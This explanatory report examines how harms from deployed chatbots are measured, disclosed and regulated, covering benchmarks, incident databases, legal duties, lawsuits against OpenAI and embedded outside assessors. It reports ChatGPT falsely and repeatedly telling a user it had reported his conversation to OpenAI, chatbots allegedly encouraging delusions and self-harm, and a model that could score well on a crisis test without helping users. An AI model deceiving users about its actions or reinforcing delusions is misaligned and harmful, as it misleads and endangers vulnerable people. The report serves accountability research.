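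A plausible stand-in for harm can be misleading, as it was in medicine. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a randomised trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. Chatbot tests could mislead in a similar way. A model that gives a helpline number whenever a user mentions despair may do very well on a crisis test, even if some users stop confiding in it and don't call anyone.

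A developer could check whether a test score predicts how users fare by randomly assigning users to two acceptable versions of a system with different scores, then asking both groups some months later about their friendships, sleep and mood. One such comparison would prove little, since the versions would differ in other ways too. Developers could rely on the score with more confidence if the version with the better score left people better off in eight comparisons out of ten, but they would need a different test if it did so in only five.

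### Why companies rely on their own records

The people Li and colleagues interviewed did not use published benchmarks to evaluate the safety of deployed systems. Those in industry described internal evaluations that drew on red teaming, usage records and user feedback. They needed results that could inform decisions about a particular product, and they changed the evaluations constantly as the product and its users changed.

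A published benchmark can't easily keep up with new slang, new drugs and new ways around safeguards, which appear in real conversations first. One interviewee cited bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which had recently become common online. He also argued that a test question is valid only until its author shares it, because developers' training data will soon include it. He gave each of his datasets an expected expiry date, and was the only one of the five interviewees who regularly updated a benchmark. Another had planned to improve his but lost the incentive because he never found out whether anyone was using it.

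Li and colleagues recruited the five people through their own contacts and social media, and relied on what the five said about their own work. The five can explain why a company might prefer its own records, but a sample this small can't show how many companies do. Still, their account fits what OpenAI has published about its own tests and the results of deployment simulation, in which recent private conversations gave better forecasts than old public ones.

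Published tests have an advantage over internal ones because outsiders can find their mistakes. Anyone can read the ImpactBench metrics and object that a man who asks for a decision should get one. The interviewees' internal evaluations might contain equally doubtful rules, and nobody outside the companies could tell. Li and colleagues want companies to describe their internal methods and tell benchmark developers when a public test no longer resembles real use, so that the two kinds of test can inform each other. One interviewee said he would need new data to update his mental health benchmark, and that such data were hard to get.

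## Who holds the evidence and who must act on it

Benchmark authors struggle to get new data because AI companies hold nearly all the conversations. Outsiders have test results and news reports of incidents, and hardly anyone has systematic records of what happened to users afterwards. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents assumed she was anxious about finding a job. OpenAI had a record of what she typed, and her family knew she had died, but normally nothing connects the two. Hospitals, coroners and banks record what happens to people but seldom mention chatbots.

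Users sometimes close this gap by sharing their own chats. Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a paranoid delusion while talking to ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the whole conversation and, according to Fortune (2025), found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI. Only OpenAI could count how many other conversations had gone wrong in similar ways.

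A company may also hold evidence without looking at it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or distress.

### What developers publish

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers and outsiders publish. They collected 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties. They looked for evaluations of the seven kinds of impact that Solaiman and colleagues list for a base system, from bias to the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand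 the result. They also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the sources were chosen. A developer that scored a perfect 3 in two of the seven categories and omitted the rest would average 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86. An academic paper on bias is included because it evaluates bias, and third-party evaluations could hardly have averaged 2.64 if such papers had scored zero in the other six categories. The comparison therefore shows that third parties describe their evaluations well, but not that they cover everything developers omit.

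The developers' scores are low in absolute terms too. Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and Mistral 0.32. Only 15 of the 186 reports mentioned the labour of data workers and content moderators. Outsiders can't supply this information because they don't know whom a company employs or what it pays them.

Some reporting has also declined. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Meta reported bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Across all developers, the score for bias fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rose to 1.09 in the third. That quarter had only 11 models, so a few good reports could explain the rise.

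Developers once published environmental figures, so they could presumably do so again. One interviewee said that companies now leave them out to avoid looking bad. Another said that evaluations often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". Hateful and other sensitive content received the most attention, which one interviewee attributed to companies' worries about their reputations.

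Reuel and colleagues scored how fully a source described an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was, so a precise result on a poor bias benchmark could score a 3. They also left out effects on people and society, because those depend on how a model is used, so their study can't show how well developers report emotional reliance or lost jobs. The seven categories it does cover are mostly the easier ones, which a developer can assess without following users.

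### Incident databases and complaints

Public incident databases record harms after they become known. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group the reports about each event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. These collections preserve cases that would otherwise be forgotten and can show the same fault in several companies' products.

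Incident databases miss most harms that no journalist hears about, including those that the victim never connects with AI. They also don't record how many people use each system. Suppose a database lists 50 incidents for a chatbot with 500 million users and five for a companion app with one million. The chatbot has ten times as many incidents, but the companion app has 50 times as many per user. This comparison also assumes that reporters are equally interested in both.

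An entry often contains too little to build a test from. If it records only that a chatbot encouraged a man's delusion, an evaluator doesn't know what he typed, how long the conversation lasted or which version of the model replied. The company could look this up if someone told it which conversation to check.

Users can report harms directly to a company, but it may not answer. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and sent 20 reports of harmful content through OpenAI's web form for European users. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, only one got a response. With so few reports, the true response rate could be as high as 25%. OpenAI might also act on a report without replying, but users who hear nothing have little reason to report again.

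### Who reads the worst conversations

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a "tiny group" searching through millions of ChatGPT messages cannot keep up with the disturbing content. OpenAI has described its monitoring in general statements that were not replies to that article. It said it combines automated systems with human review to identify and block harmful material (OpenAI, 2025). Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes the company's statement that "a small team trained on our usage policies" reviews the conversations of users who plan to harm others. For users in distress, OpenAI says ChatGPT shows local crisis resources and encourages them to contact professionals or people they trust.

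OpenAI could not realistically have staff read every worrying conversation. At its 2025 rate, about 1.5 million of a billion weekly users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each reviewer read 100 conversations a day, five days a week, OpenAI would need 3,000 reviewers to read one conversation from each of these users. A small team can check a sample of a classifier's ratings, but it can't step in each time someone is in danger. Users in danger therefore depend on how the model replies, which is a good reason to test its replies.

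Many more people read chats to improve models. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people do this for OpenAI, and that the prompts they read can include sensitive personal information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) adds that OpenAI anonymises the conversations but acknowledges that some sensitive details may remain visible.

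### Duties after release

Several laws require companies to tell an authority about harm after an AI system is released, but few can be used to make them run a new test. The table shows the legal position as of December 2026.

| Source of the duty | What triggers it | Who receives the information | Can it force a new test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident, once the postponed rules apply | National authority | Possibly, through the required investigation |
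| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, most powerful models | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Yes, if it undermines the company's risk assessment |
| California's companion chatbot law | A yearly deadline, from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | No |
| California's frontier model law | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Not directly |
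| Federal Trade Commission | The commission's own decision | The commission | Yes, through a settlement or order |

The benefits assistant would be a high-risk system in the EU. Its provider would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone had died, and then investigate. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, but the companies that build the most powerful models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce that duty a year later.

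Most leading developers have agreed to meet that duty by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that Meta declined to sign. Under the code, companies should look for incidents in news reports, social media and incident databases as well as their own records. A death counts as an incident even if the model led to it only indirectly. If an incident seriously weakens a company's case that its model's risks are acceptable, the company must revise its assessment, which may require new evaluations.

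This rule comes closer than any other in the table to requiring a test because one user was harmed. However, the assessment concerns *systemic* risks. Every signatory must assess four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation, which the code defines in terms of large populations or important decision-makers. A company could report a user's suicide and reasonably conclude that none of these four assessments needed to change.

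California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. One of them, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and it lets users sue over violations that injure them. It also requires a yearly report on how often the operator referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in distress or because the chatbot has become better at detecting distress, and the operator doesn't have to find out what happened to any user.

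SB 53 covers the developers of the most advanced models and mainly addresses catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. Sixty unrelated suicides would therefore not qualify. The law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, much as the British government proposed in 2023, but only for this narrow class of events.

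The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has wider discretion. In September 2025 it began a study by ordering seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. Such a study can lead to a public report but not a penalty. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the commission had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations.

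An investigation of that kind can lead to compulsory testing. In 2023 the FTC settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for five years and to test any similar system it used later.

### Lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states also say that OpenAI misled the public into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). To assess that claim, a court may want to know what OpenAI tested,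 what it found and what it told users.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also mentions dozens of private cases, a suit by Florida in June and one by British Columbia in September. Eight attorneys general brought the states' suits, all but one of them Republicans, compared with 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

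A complaint is weak evidence by itself. Lawyers choose the worst conversations, and OpenAI has not yet had a chance to answer each allegation in court. AsiaOne notes that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, although the states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. The evidence could become much stronger if the cases proceed, because courts can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its staff testify under oath. In the private cases, families can also describe what happened after the conversation, which the company does not know.

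OpenAI's defence relies partly on its own statistics. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), the company released its first report on teenagers' use in October. It also told reporters that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. The average would still be only 14.6 minutes if 95% of them used it for eight minutes a day and the other 5% used it for 140 minutes. OpenAI could show how many teenagers use it that heavily by publishing the full distribution. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media also questioned whether the company knows which of its users are teenagers.

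Most cases may settle before a court rules on causation. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over social media addiction and required stronger protections for children. A settlement with OpenAI could similarly require testing, but it could also keep the most useful documents out of public view.

Lawsuits can discourage testing too. A company that measures sycophancy in March and does nothing until June has created evidence against itself, which is the problem Selbst identified with written impact assessments. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith. This protection would help only if it covered publishing a bad result but not ignoring it. Otherwise a company could report a harm, leave the product unchanged, and still be protected.

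### Access for outside evaluators

Third-party evaluators can see more if a developer invites them in, but the developer then sets the terms. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR did disclose this at the top of its post.

Transluce published a template of the agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for its mental health evaluation. It also released a dataset, designed to protect privacy, on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Other evaluators can now use data that previously only OpenAI and Anthropic had.

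In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later the company named four organisations whose staff would work inside it, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains its terms:

- Transluce has six weeks of access to a handful of models and to selected internal evaluations, and it says that this is not comparable to employee-level access.
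- It takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing and equipment and must approve the staff who take part.
- It may ask for more access, and it will report what OpenAI granted or refused.
- It controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information beforehand.
- It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. The public may therefore learn that a restriction changed Transluce's conclusions without learning what the missing evidence was.

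Apollo Research has a larger team and more time, with six people for four months. It also has the right to explain the limits on its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). However, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

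Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise but is still welcome, because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. That seems fair. Anthropic had made a similar pledge before OpenAI did. In October it announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions to their reports but not veto them.

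Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers that month, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that unclear rules and fear among their former colleagues could weaken third-party accountability.

In its principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay protects users from security flaws that criminals could exploit as soon as they read about them. It is harder to justify when a chatbot encourages delusions, because families could use the warning immediately.

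The four embedded assessments cover the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring, but none is about what happens to users. Transluce will examine how well internal tests detect manipulation, which is close to the subject, but it won't follow anyone who was manipulated. The companies have given outsiders the most access for the risks that their safety frameworks already cover.

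### Conflicts of interest and privacy

A developer has a commercial reason not to find some harms. It may earn more when people use its chatbot for longer, and it may pay damages when a fault becomes public. It also decides which harms to look for, how to define them and whether to publish the result. These choices can affect the findings even if nobody lies. If a developer's definition of unhealthy attachment requires a user to say she has given up her friends, the developer will find far fewer cases than if it also counts users who cancel plans to keep talking to the chatbot.

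But developers also have the best data, and they can change the model, which no outside evaluator can do. Outside evaluators have interests too, since an alarming report attracts attention and funding, and a lenient one may get them invited back.

Privacy is a serious objection to giving outsiders the conversations, because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else and every additional reader increases the risk of exposure. The objection is weaker because OpenAI's contractors already read some of them. It also applies only to the conversations. OpenAI could publish its classifier's error rates, its full definitions and the distribution of time spent on ChatGPT without exposing anyone, so users' privacy is not a reason to withhold them.

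To learn about outcomes, researchers would have to link conversations to what happened to users afterwards, with the users' consent. Britain's OpenSAFELY service is a possible model. Researchers write a program, the service runs it on patients' health records, and the researchers see only the totals. A health service and an AI company could do the same with volunteers who agreed to have their chats linked to their hospital records. Neither could do it alone, so a government would probably have to arrange it.

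Such a study would have to be very large. At the rate OpenAI reported, about 1,500 of a million volunteers would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If half of them used one acceptable version of ChatGPT and half used another, and 5% of one group and 4% of the other were later admitted to hospital, the difference would be smaller than the margin of error of about two percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about 13,500 people showing these signs. That would mean recruiting nine million volunteers or following the first million for at least nine weeks, and probably much longer, because many of the same people would show signs every week.
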